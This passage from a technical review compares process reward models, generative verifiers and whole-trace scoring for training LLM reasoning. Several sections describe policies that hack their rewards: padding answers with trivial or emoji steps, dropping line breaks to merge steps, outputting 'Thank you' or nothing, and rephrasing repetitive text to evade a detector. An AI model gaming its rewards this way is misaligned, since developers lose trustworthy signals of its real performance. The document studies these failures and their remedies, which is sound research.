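The evidence is weakest for open-ended tasks. Yin and colleagues report that a policy trained with DG-PRM won more often on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two tests of general requests. But GPT-4o wrote the criteria, scored the steps by default and judged the final answers, so the policy may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o scores highly. Most of their science and common-sense test questions were multiple choice or true-or-false, which a program can check.

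DG-PRM also takes a lot of computation. Building the tree took about 7,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens per training example on StrategyQA, although a developer can reuse the tree afterwards. On PRMBench, DG-PRM scored 4.8 points higher than a critic that wrote 50 analyses and voted. Scoring with DG-PRM took half as much computation as the critic, but that is still many times what a single analysis takes.

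### The steps still come from elsewhere

DG-PRM adapts its criteria to each step but splits the text at line breaks or at labels such as "Step 1". In a letter or a story, a line break usually marks a paragraph, which may not be a step in any useful sense. GenPRM relies on a prompt to produce numbered steps for its training data, and ThinkPRM uses labels from PRM800K, where the step boundaries are already fixed. In Xiong's system, the policy divides its own output into chunks, and the judge can't change the boundaries. These verifiers therefore address DeepSeek's second limitation, that correctness is hard to judge, more directly than its first, that steps are hard to define.

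Xiong's experiments also suggest that step boundaries still matter when a judge writes out its reasoning. Self-marked chunks helped the small judges that wrote analyses but not the supervised judges that gave only verdicts. If writing an analysis made up for bad boundaries, the judges that wrote one should have gained less from the chunks. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it improved judges of this size far more than written analysis did.

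There is also some evidence that a generative verifier can learn from steps of one kind and score steps of another. Xiong's judges trained on chunks that the policy had marked, yet they still did well on ProcessBench, which comes with its own steps.

A more direct test would give one trained generative verifier the same traces cut in several ways and compare its verdicts. Xiong and colleagues changed the boundaries only in the training data, and the ablations by Zhao and colleagues vary the labels, the analysis and the code, but not the boundaries. The closest result comes from Liu and colleagues, whose discriminative PRMs chose answers about equally well when scoring at random positions. Generative verifiers might be at least as robust to boundary changes, but neither Xiong's nor Zhao's experiments establish this.

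Even if written reasoning makes a verifier's accuracy less sensitive to how a developer divides a trace into steps, it makes the amount of computation more sensitive to that choice. If each analysis takes 200 tokens, a solution with 6 steps needs 1,200 tokens of checking. A thinking model's trace with 150 steps of 30 tokens each is 4,500 tokens long and needs 30,000 tokens of checking, or 240,000 with eight attempts per step. A discriminative verifier would only have to output 150 scores. The extra computation matters most in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the verifier has to check many traces for every question.

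## Judging the whole reasoning trace

Another reply to DeepSeek is to replace separate step scores with a trajectory-level judgment, in which a verifier reads the whole trace and returns one verdict. Nobody has to decide where a step begins or ends, and the verdict can still depend on the reasoning.

A trajectory-level verifier works without a known answer and can reject a solution that reaches 6 through two errors that cancel out. A program that checks only the final answer needs the correct answer in advance. It compares the pencil solution's answer, 16, with the correct answer, 6, and ignores lines 1 to 5.

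| Method | What it reads | What it learns from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The final answer | Nothing, but it needs the known answer | Right or wrong |
| ORM | The whole trace | Whether the final answer was right | One score |
| Whole-proof verifier | The whole proof | Experts' grades for whole proofs | A critique and one score |
| PRM | The trace, step by step | A label for each step | One score per step |

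An ORM learns only from final answers, so it might ignore the rest of the trace. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* by replacing every step except the last with steps from other traces. Their ORMs became much less accurate, and the 7-billion-parameter versions lost more accuracy than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. ORMs therefore do use the earlier text, but the test doesn't show that they follow its logic, since an ORM could detect that the borrowed steps don't fit the answer without checking any of them.

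### Why a corrected mistake is hard to score

Suppose the model calculates 30 × 5 as 120 in line 3 of the pencil solution, then writes "Wait, 30 × 5 is 150", finds that 18 pencils are left and answers 6. A reader would accept this solution, but an accurate PRM still gives line 3 a low score, say 0.20, because that line is wrong. If the developer ranks solutions by their lowest step score, this one gets 0.20, the same as the solution that never corrects the error and answers 16.

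The usual training labels add to the problem. Uesato's labels also mark the correction as incorrect, and Lightman's stop before it, so neither teaches a PRM to recognise a recovery. Labels based on the chance of success credit the correction, but they can still mark the slip as bad.

Lee and colleagues trained their PRMs only on steps up to the first wrong one, as is common. They tried combining the step scores by taking the minimum, the average, the product or only the last score, and found only marginal differences. Using only the last score should in principle avoid penalizing an early mistake. It made little difference, perhaps because the PRMs had never been trained to score steps after a mistake.

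They also tested verifiers on solutions from ProcessBench that contain at least one wrong step but reach the right answer. These solutions made up 15.3% of the cases. PRMs did particularly badly at recognising that these answers were right. Moving from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs and made the PRMs worse.

Lee and colleagues call these "aha" traces, but their selection rule doesn't require the model to notice its mistake, so the group can include solutions like Uesato's face-mask example, which a PRM is meant to reject. Because every trace in the group has a right answer, a verifier that approved every trace would make no mistakes on this test. The test is good evidence that PRMs predict answers poorly on these traces, but weaker evidence that they misjudge the reasoning.

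### Step scorers on long traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which tests error detection on the long traces of reasoning models. It contains 1,236 traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The researchers first split the traces at double line breaks, but found that this gave annotators too many steps, many of them trivial, so they used GPT-4 to group the steps into sections that each handle one subtask. The traces averaged 16.4 sections and about 4,400 tokens.

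Annotators then marked every section that contained an error. ProcessBench covers only the first error, which is of little use for judging a trace that contains a mistake, a recovery and another mistake. The table shows some of the results. Recall is the share of wrong sections that a judge found, precision is the share of flagged sections that were wrong, and F1 combines the two.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
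|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a critic | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted as a critic | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a critic | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

The best PRM missed more than two thirds of the wrong sections, and four other PRMs had F1 scores of about 12 or lower. But most of the critics, which read the whole trace and listed its faulty sections, did no better than the best PRM. Finding every error in a long trace was hard for these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, whether or not they scored it piece by piece.

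The F1 scores also depend on a rough threshold. A PRM counted as flagging a section if it scored that section more than one standard deviation below the dataset average. Ranking the sections within each trace gives a better picture of the best PRM. The section it scored lowest contained an error 49% of the time. Its F1 was 29.6 on mathematics, 23.8 on programming and 34.2 on general reasoning, so it did not do consistently worse outside mathematics.

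Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, looked at reranking instead. For each problem in three mathematics competitions, they sampled between 8 and 64 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model. They compared two ways of choosing among these answers. Majority voting picks the most common answer, while Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM picked the answer whose lowest step score was highest.

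Their abstract reports that PRMs underperform majority voting on these models, but their table shows something closer to a tie. Of the 24 comparisons, 17 were equal, majority voting won 5 and the PRM won 2. Most of the differences were about 3.3 points, which is one problem out of the 30 in each AIME competition.

A tie is a poor result for the PRM, since majority voting needs no verifier. Better selection could have raised the score, because with 64 samples from QwQ-32B, at least one answer was right on 93.3% of the AIME 2025 problems, but both methods picked a right answer on only 76.7%. Feng and colleagues don't state whether the PRM scored the models' long thinking or only the solutions written up afterwards, so the result doesn't show that false starts and corrections caused the PRM's poor result.

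The two reasoning models did better as judges of their own answers. QwQ-32B reached 90.0% on AIME 2024 with 32 samples, against 86.7% for majority voting. But on hard problems, they approved many wrong solutions. For one competition problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, and only 2 of those were right. DeltaBench is another reason for caution about self-judgment, because DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models.

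### Adding a score for the strategy

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) keeps step scores but adds a score for the whole trace. Zou, Yang and colleagues point out that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long, untidy thinking before a short, orderly response, while most PRMs were trained only on text like the response. When a 72-billion-parameter PRM scored the thinking of DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model on 1,000 problems, its scores for the two models overlapped heavily. Its scores for their final responses overlapped less.

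Their own PRM takes a problem, the thinking and the response as input. The training target for each step of the thinking combines three scores:

- alignment, which measures how close the step is in meaning to the corresponding step of the final response;
- quality, which is GPT-4o's rating of the step's logic;
- coherence, which measures how well the step follows from the one before, compared with steps from unrelated traces.

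The weighting favours whichever of the three is highest, so a useful step doesn't lose too much for being unlike anything in the response. But the alignment formula pairs the steps of the thinking with those of the response in order, and assumes both have the same number. Thinking that backtracks won't match a tidy response in this way.

For the trajectory score, GPT-4o reads the whole output and extracts a template of its strategy. For the pencil problem, the template might be to find the total, subtract what the pupils take and divide the rest by the number of classrooms. Another model then writes $N$ new solutions that follow the template, and the score is the share that reach the right answer:

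$$r_{\text{final}} = \frac{\text{number of correct solutions}}{N}$$

The original pencil solution, which answers 16, would do well on this score because its plan is sound. The step scores have to catch the bad multiplication. The two kinds of score therefore measure different things, and the PRM adds them together:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \alpha\, r_{\text{final}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $r_t$ is the score for step $t$ and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the trajectory score.

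Zou and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter PRM to choose 1,000 training examples from 59,000 traces. A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them reached 84.8% on MATH500, compared with 78.8% using examples chosen by people and 77.0% using examples chosen by the 72-billion-parameter PRM. In reinforcement learning, adding their PRM's score to the answer check raised a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 94.8% on MATH500, compared with 89.6% for the answer check alone and 92.8% when an earlier PRM was added.

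The trajectory score seems to matter. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the fine-tuned model reached 81.2% on MATH500 and solved one of 15 AIME 2025 problems. With $\alpha$ at 1.0, it reached 84.8% and solved five. No experiment removes the step scores, so the benefit of keeping them is unknown. No single weight in this comparison reproduces the main results. The reported 40.0% on AIME 2024 appears only at 0.8 and the 84.8% on MATH500 only at 1.0, which suggests that the researchers may have picked the best weight for each test.

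Reinforcement learning with this PRM discards the location of errors anyway. The program averages the step scores, adds the trajectory score and turns the total into one advantage for the whole answer, so good and bad steps in the same answer get the same credit.

### DeepSeek's verifier for whole proofs

Ten months after the DeepSeek-R1 report, DeepSeek published a method for judging reasoning without step scores. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain that rewarding final answers is fundamentally limited because flawed logic can reach a right answer and many proofs have no final answer to check. They also found that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious gaps.

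Their verifier reads a problem, a complete proof and a grading guide. It writes an analysis of the proof's faults and then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatally flawed one. For training, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier earns

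$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that its output has the right format. Experts never had to divide a proof into steps or label any part of it.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults that justify it. Xiong's step judge has a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues respond with meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of analyses to train this second model, and its rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ then multiplies the verifier's reward:

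$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and the verifier was trained to get high ratings from it, so part of the rise could reflect errors that the meta-verifier misses.

The second check also covers only the faults that the verifier names. Under its instructions, an analysis that finds no fault is acceptable even if the proof contains obvious errors. The score reward penalises a verifier that passes a bad proof. But if a proof has three fatal errors, a verifier that gives the right score and names just one of them can still earn the full reward, so nothing in the training encourages it to list every error.

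The researchers then used the verifier's score to reward a model that writes proofs. That model also has to assess its own proof, and the assessment counts for 24% of its reward. If a proof deserves 0, the model receives 0.24 for giving it that score and describing the faults accurately, but nothing for rating it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder training examples. The researchers had it analyse each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. A proof got a low label if enough of the analyses that gave it the lowest score passed this check, and a label of 1 if no analysis found a valid fault. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. For proofs, DeepSeek appears to have found a workable solution to the labelling problem it raised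 earlier.

Human experts graded the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 in all, and could continue for up to 16 rounds.

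These results weaken the broadest reading of DeepSeek's objection, that feedback on reasoning is impractical because nobody can define a step. DeepSeek also trained a policy against a learned reward model, which it had avoided for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because of reward hacking. But Shao and colleagues don't compare their verifier with one that scores steps, so they don't show that whole-proof scores work better. Their system also handles only mathematical proofs, for which experts share fairly clear standards of rigour.

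Steps still appear in the critique, because the verifier is instructed to discuss the proof's key steps and any steps it doubted, and to explain whether each is correct. The verifier selects the passages itself. They can overlap, vary in length or leave out parts of the proof, because no program has to assign each one a number.

### A comparison across fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues made the direct comparison missing from the other designs. They trained four verifiers from the same starting models: discriminative and generative versions of an ORM and a PRM. All four read a question and a trace, and the PRMs used steps split at double line breaks.

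The researchers trained the mathematics PRMs on the human labels in PRM800K. For the wider comparison, they used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and history. Answer keys supplied the labels for the ORMs, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps for the PRMs.

The verifiers then chose the best of several answers. In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as Lightman's had, and the generative ORM slightly outperformed the generative PRM. Across the 14 subjects, the discriminative PRM lost its advantage, the generative PRM did worse than the other three verifiers, and the generative ORM did best overall. The generative ORM also did best on a separate set of graduate-level science questions, and on medical and legal questions it either beat the generative PRM or came close.

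One proposed explanation is length. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. For example, when step scores are multiplied, their logarithms are added, so independent errors accumulate. If each step's error has a variance of 0.01 on this scale, a typical error changes the score of a 6-step trace by about 28% and the score of a 150-step trace by a factor of more than three.

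The limit for ORMs depends on an assumption about how much their errors vary. A real ORM may not meet that assumption on much longer traces, where it, like a PRM, has more places to miss a mistake. In the experiments, though, both PRMs lost more accuracy than the ORMs as traces grew longer. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the verifier's gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM but only −0.06 for the discriminative one, so length alone doesn't explain the results.

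Label quality is another explanation. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM performed much worse. In the wider comparison, the ORMs had nearly perfect labels from an answer key, while the PRMs had labels from a fallible model. The comparison therefore shows how PRMs perform with the labels developers can usually afford, not how they would perform with good ones.

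The generative PRM also had less training data than the generative ORM, with 94,156 examples against 171,780. An analysis was included only if every verdict up to the first error matched the step labels. Analyses of long traces often failed this requirement, so the training examples were shorter than the traces used for testing. The subjects with the largest mismatch in length also showed the smallest gains. But when the researchers improved the labels and relaxed the requirement, the PRM had more examples and did no better, so the cause remains uncertain.

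The comparison has several limits. Lee and colleagues trained the verifiers only on fixed examples, without reinforcement learning, and updated only a small set of added parameters. They never varied the step boundaries, so badly placed cuts may have contributed to the PRMs' results. The MMLU-Pro questions have answers that a program can check, so the comparison doesn't cover advice or open-ended writing. The generative ORM also took about 114 times as long per trace as the discriminative verifiers, and Lee and colleagues still recommend a discriminative PRM for short traces with clean labels.

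### The case for training on steps

The strongest result in favor of step labels comes from Xiong and colleagues, who compared their step judge with the verifier from *RL Tango* (2025). Both are generative verifiers with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning. The RL Tango verifier also comments on every step, but its reward depends on its format and on whether its final verdict on the answer is correct. On ProcessBench, the step-trained judge scored 61.9 and the RL Tango verifier scored 43.9. Xiong and colleagues conclude that step labels provide a much richer training signal, although balancing the training examples also contributed to their judge's score.

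ProcessBench also favours Xiong's judge. A verifier gets credit on a flawed solution only if it finds the first wrong step, and Xiong's judge was trained on nearly the same task, giving a verdict on one chunk at a time. The RL Tango verifier, by contrast, could get its full reward even if it rejected a flawed solution for the wrong reason or pointed to a later error. The ranking can change with the task, since the generative ORM generally beat the generative PRM when Lee and colleagues used ProcessBench solutions to test whether verifiers could tell if the final answer was right.

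Training on outcomes can also produce good step judges. Feng and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to find the first error, and the models scored 83.5 and 83.7 on ProcessBench, above every trained PRM in the comparison. Both models are much larger than Xiong's judge, and DeepSeek-R1 had also learned from worked examples, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards. In a smaller experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to solve problems. Its ability to find errors rose along with its accuracy, and at first rose faster than accuracy on two of the four parts of ProcessBench.

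A fair comparison would start both training methods from the same model and give them the same traces and total computation, including rollouts. The test traces would include corrected errors, uncorrected errors and right answers reached by bad reasoning. People would judge whether each trace is sound as a whole and mark every uncorrected error. Researchers could then compare how well each verifier judges soundness, how many of the uncorrected errors it finds, and how much a policy improves when trained against it. ProcessBench covers only part of the second measure.

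### What a single verdict loses

The biggest drawback of scoring the whole trace is poor credit assignment. Shao and colleagues train their proof writer with GRPO and give each proof a single score, so a correct lemma in a failed proof gets the same negative advantage as the error that made the proof fail.

A single verdict also comes late. Xiong and colleagues' judge can reject a chunk as soon as the policy writes it, so the policy doesn't build on the mistake. A whole-proof verifier needs a finished proof, and DeepSeek's model may write up to 128,000 tokens in one attempt. Giving the verifier an unfinished proof wouldn't help much, because proofs with severe omissions score 0 under the grading guide. Checking a whole trace can also take longer. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the generative PRM was 1.87 times as fast as the generative ORM because it stopped at the first error, but this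 also made it miss later corrections.

A written critique can show where an error is, even when a single score for the whole trace can't. In DeepSeek's search, the model receives a proof and an analysis of its faults, then writes a new version. It can repair one lemma and keep the rest without anyone marking where the lemma begins. The model also revised proofs using its own assessments, and its average score on a set of olympiad problems, as graded by DeepSeek's verifier, rose substantially over up to seven revisions.

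This helps only as far as the critique is accurate and complete. On DeltaBench, the best critic found 57% of the wrong sections, and most of the sections it flagged were correct. Meta-verification should reduce such false alarms, but it doesn't reward the verifier for finding every error.

The critique also doesn't fix credit assignment by itself, because GRPO uses only the score, not the text. A developer could have a program find the passage that the critique identifies as faulty and penalise only those tokens. That would require marking where the passage starts and ends, but not dividing the whole trace into steps. *RL Tango* takes a related approach and turns its verifier's comments on individual steps into rewards for the policy. It divides these rewards by the number of steps so that the policy can't gain just by writing more of them. A verifier can therefore learn from whole-trace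 labels and still supply step rewards, but the policy's training then depends again on how the trace is divided into steps.

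## Step rewards in large-scale reinforcement learning

A policy trained on step rewards can change the number of steps as well as their quality. Suppose a developer starts a new step at every blank line and adds up the step scores. Six useful steps that score 0.90 each would earn 5.4, while 20 trivial steps that score 0.95 each would earn 19, even if they don't solve the problem. When scores are summed this way, a loose definition of a step lets the policy hack the reward by adding trivial steps.

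### Padding the solution

A few months before the DeepSeek-R1 report, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed this happening. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward combined a reward for right answers with the sum of a PRM's scores for all the steps of a solution. The PRM was trained on labels from the Math-Shepherd rule.

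The model learned to pad its solutions with unnecessary steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which the PRM scored above 0.90, then wrote steps containing only a single word or an emoji. The solution received a total reward of 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, it must have had well over 100 steps.

The PRM gave some of this padding low scores, such as 0.13 for the step "nothing", but even that step raised the total because its score was above zero. A more accurate PRM would reduce the gain from padding, but it would have to score empty steps at zero to remove the gain entirely.

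Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, which they call Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.90, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.20 earns −0.70, so extra steps can only cost the policy reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. When these rewards are added up from any step to the end, the later scores cancel and only that step's own score remains. (The last step gets no process reward, because the answer check covers it.)

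| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Answer check alone | 30.58% |
| Answer check and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Answer check and Clip | 30.30% |
| Answer check and Delta | 30.68% |
| Answer check, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first pass through the data, because accuracy later got worse. The researchers used the same PRM and the same way of marking steps throughout, so the difference between 11% and 31% comes from how they combined the scores, and they didn't need a better definition of a step to stop the collapse.

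The remedies are weaker evidence for using a PRM at all, because the best version beats the answer check by less than one point. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combined remedy beat the answer check in every comparison but one, though the strongest model rose only from 83.30% before training to 83.38% after it. Adding an ORM to the answer check did not improve accuracy, which was 30.57%.

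Gao and colleagues also normalised the step scores as DeepSeek's GRPO paper proposes. Accuracy held at 29.66% after two passes through the data but fell to 12.36% by the fifth. If DeepSeek's unpublished trials used this method, they may have failed for the same reason.

### Differences remove the gain from padding

Rewarding each step for the change in value it produces also stops padding, because the total reward depends only on the values at the start and end of the trace. The same holds when a learned scorer replaces the exact value. If the scorer gives the question alone 0.60 and the finished pencil solution 0.90, the step rewards add up to 0.30, however many steps there are.

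The scorer can still be wrong about the finished solution. An exact value would drop to 0 once the solution gave the wrong answer, 16. A learned scorer might still give 0.90, and the wrong solution would then earn as much as a right one. Training would favour any wording that raises the scorer's estimate without making the answer right. But with a starting score of 0.60 and a maximum of 1, the steps can earn at most 0.40 in total, whereas a sum of raw scores has no upper limit.

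Delta has a similar weakness. A routine line that scores 0.98 gets more process reward than a difficult but necessary one that scores 0.80, so training still somewhat favors easy lines, although the policy can't accumulate the difference by writing more of them.

### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of step rewards with their minimum. Developers often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, and Cheng and colleagues argue that training should optimize the same score. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and every later step gets zero.

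Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. If line 3 of the pencil solution scores −0.70 and is the worst line, lines 1 to 3 each have a return of −0.70 and lines 4 to 6 have a return of 0. Adding harmless lines changes none of this. But the correct multiplication in line 2 now shares the blame for line 3. Cheng and colleagues justify this on the ground that the earlier steps led the model to write the bad one, which is hard to accept for a correct calculation that has nothing to do with the mistake. (In practice they use a smooth approximation to the minimum, which spreads the blame a little differently.)

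They trained three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed rewards, training of the mathematics-specialised 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, the model reached 49.3% using the PRM alone, compared with 48.3% using the answer check alone. The runs that used a PRM needed only about 30% as many updates as the answer check alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH500.

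The PRM-only result is a weaker answer to DeepSeek than it looks, even though training used no feedback on whether the policy's answers were right. Reward hacking set in at update 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw it in every run that relied on the PRM alone. They report the best saved version of each model, which a developer can pick only by testing on problems with known answers.

Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%, 5 points above the answer check alone. Of those 5 points, 4.5 come from AMC 2023, a test with only 40 problems, of which the combined method solved 33 and the answer check 24.

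### The opposite trick

In another run, the policy learned to write fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues had subtracted the average step score of the other answers once for every step. If that average is 0.10, an answer with ten steps loses 1.0 and an answer with one step loses 0.10, even if their scores had the same total before the subtraction.

A program split the answers into steps at double line breaks, so the policy stopped writing double line breaks. One answer on the median of a triangle fills a page with coordinates and formulas without a blank line, and the PRM scored it as one step. The answer, √545, is also wrong; the median is 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed the missing line breaks by changing the subtraction so that it no longer depended on the number of steps.

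Gao's policy produced more steps and Cheng's merged them, in each case because of how the reward was calculated. Both policies could do this because they controlled the step boundaries through the layout of their text. A segmenter that ignored blank lines would have made merging much harder. The lack of a definition of a step therefore contributes to reward hacking, but a developer can change either the segmenter or the reward calculation, and changing the calculation is easier.

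Better step boundaries would not fix the most common failure of the PRM-only runs, in which the policy stopped trying to solve the problem and output "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Such an answer has only one possible step. A discriminative PRM scores each step from left to right without access to later ones, so it gave a high score to a polite opening that contained no error. A check on the final answer would catch this failure.

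### Hacking without steps

DeepSeek encountered reward hacking in a part of its training that did not reward individual steps. The second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 included general requests, whose answers no program can check. The *DeepSeek-R1* report describes a reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, that gives a single score based only on the final summary, not the reasoning before it. The researchers found that longer training against preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, which they document in a supplement, so they used those rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates.

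So reward hacking doesn't require steps, and it counts against PRMs in particular only if they are easier to exploit than other learned rewards. Summed step scores evidently are, because the policy can raise the total without limit. It is less clear that a PRM with a bounded reward is worse than the helpfulness model, which DeepSeek judged useful enough to keep for a short stretch of training. DeepSeek doesn't report whether it tried a PRM in the same way.

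Even an answer check can reward bad behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards used alongside the answer check, training collapsed at update 365. The collapse took only five updates. The model had begun producing long, repetitive text that still ended in a right answer, so the check kept rewarding it. The researchers tried to detect the repetition with a program and withhold the reward, but the model then repeated itself in different words.

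### Step rewards learned from final answers

Implicit PRMs address DeepSeek's complaint about retraining more directly. In the classification by Zheng and colleagues, these models derive step rewards from weaker information, such as whether the final answer was right. One version, FreePRM, estimates the step labels from the final result. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a formula that doesn't require step labels.

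The reward model in PRIME is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and developers compare it with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score of an answer $y$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The score is positive if $\pi_\phi$ considers the answer more likely than the reference model does. Training on outcome labels raises the score of answers that turned out right and lowers the score of those that turned out wrong.

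A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Each term is the reward for one token. Suppose the reference model gives "120" in line 3 of the pencil solution a probability of 0.30, and the reward model gives it 0.10. The token's reward is $\beta \log(0.10/0.30)$, or about $-1.10\beta$. If the two models give every token in line 2 the same probability, the reward for that line is zero. Token rewards can therefore show where the error is, even though the training labels only mark whether the final answer was right.

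The reward for a step is the sum of its token rewards, so a developer can put the step boundaries anywhere, or leave them out, without changing the total. Padding also earns less reward than it does with an ordinary PRM. Text sampled from the reference model gets zero or less on average, because the token reward is a logarithm whose average under that model can't be positive. A policy that has moved away from the reference model could still find tokens that the reward model overrates.

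*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested implicit PRMs before PRIME used them in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained them on 33,000 mathematics instructions with eight solutions each and used them to choose among finished answers. Adding step-level training data did not improve results further. This is some evidence against the view that a PRM needs well-defined steps, although the particular step data may have been poor. For their models and tasks, the researchers could also drop the reference model without losing accuracy, which saves some computation.

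PRIME updates the reward model during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later editions cover the method, PRIME derives the process rewards from outcome labels on the policy's current answers. It then combines them with the outcome rewards and compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. The fresh training data requires almost no extra work, because the policy already has to generate those answers and a program already checks them. When the policy starts using a phrase that the reward model scores too highly, the wrong answers containing it become negative training examples for the reward model.

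This largely answers DeepSeek's objection that retraining a PRM needs more resources, at least for labels, though the developer still has to store and update a second model. The larger limitation is that the method needs a reliable verdict on each answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that it applies only to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. PRIME therefore works only where DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answer check also works, and is worth using only if it improves on that check.

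In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, PRIME's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, while two models trained from the same starting point with only an answer check averaged 48.0% and 48.3%. Different groups trained these models with different recipes, so a gap of less than one point is weak evidence for or against the implicit rewards.

### Where the boundaries fall during training

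The remedies so far make the number of steps matter less. *PRPO* contains the most striking evidence on whether the position of the boundaries also matters. The method cuts each answer at up to five points, chosen where the model's distribution over the next token is most spread out and kept at least ten tokens apart. Every answer therefore has at most six segments, and the policy can't increase its reward by writing more of them.

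A PRM scores each segment between 0 and 1. The method normalises the score $r$ by the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution, then adds the answer's outcome reward $R$ minus the group average $\bar R$. Every token in the segment receives the result as its advantage:

$$A = \frac{r - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar R)$$

A right answer gets an outcome reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. If one of the four answers in a group for the pencil problem is right, the average reward is −0.5, so each wrong answer has an outcome term of −0.5. If the cuts separate the lines and the PRM gives line 2 a score of 0.97 and line 3 a score of 0.20, line 2 gets an advantage of about +1.13 and line 3 about −1.54, whereas ordinary GRPO would penalise both lines equally.

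Under this formula, a wrong answer can also be reinforced from beginning to end if the PRM scores every segment highly enough. If half the answers in a group are right, a wrong answer has an outcome term of −1. A segment that the PRM scores at 0.90 adds 1.38, so its tokens have a positive advantage.

On MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 64.4% with PRPO, 64.2% with PURE and 61.2% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% with PRPO, 71.4% with PURE and 69.8% with GRPO. The test has 500 problems, so PRPO's lead over PURE is one problem for the smaller model and three for the larger.

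The researchers then kept the method and changed only the cuts, using the smaller model:

| Position of the cuts | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Points of greatest uncertainty | 64.4% |
| Segments of equal length | 29.8% |
| Random points | 2.4% |

They explain that arbitrary segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any reward for a segment reinforces mistakes or suppresses sound work. DeepSeek's argument depends on this result, because splitting steps at random positions made little difference when Liu and colleagues used PRMs to rerank finished answers.

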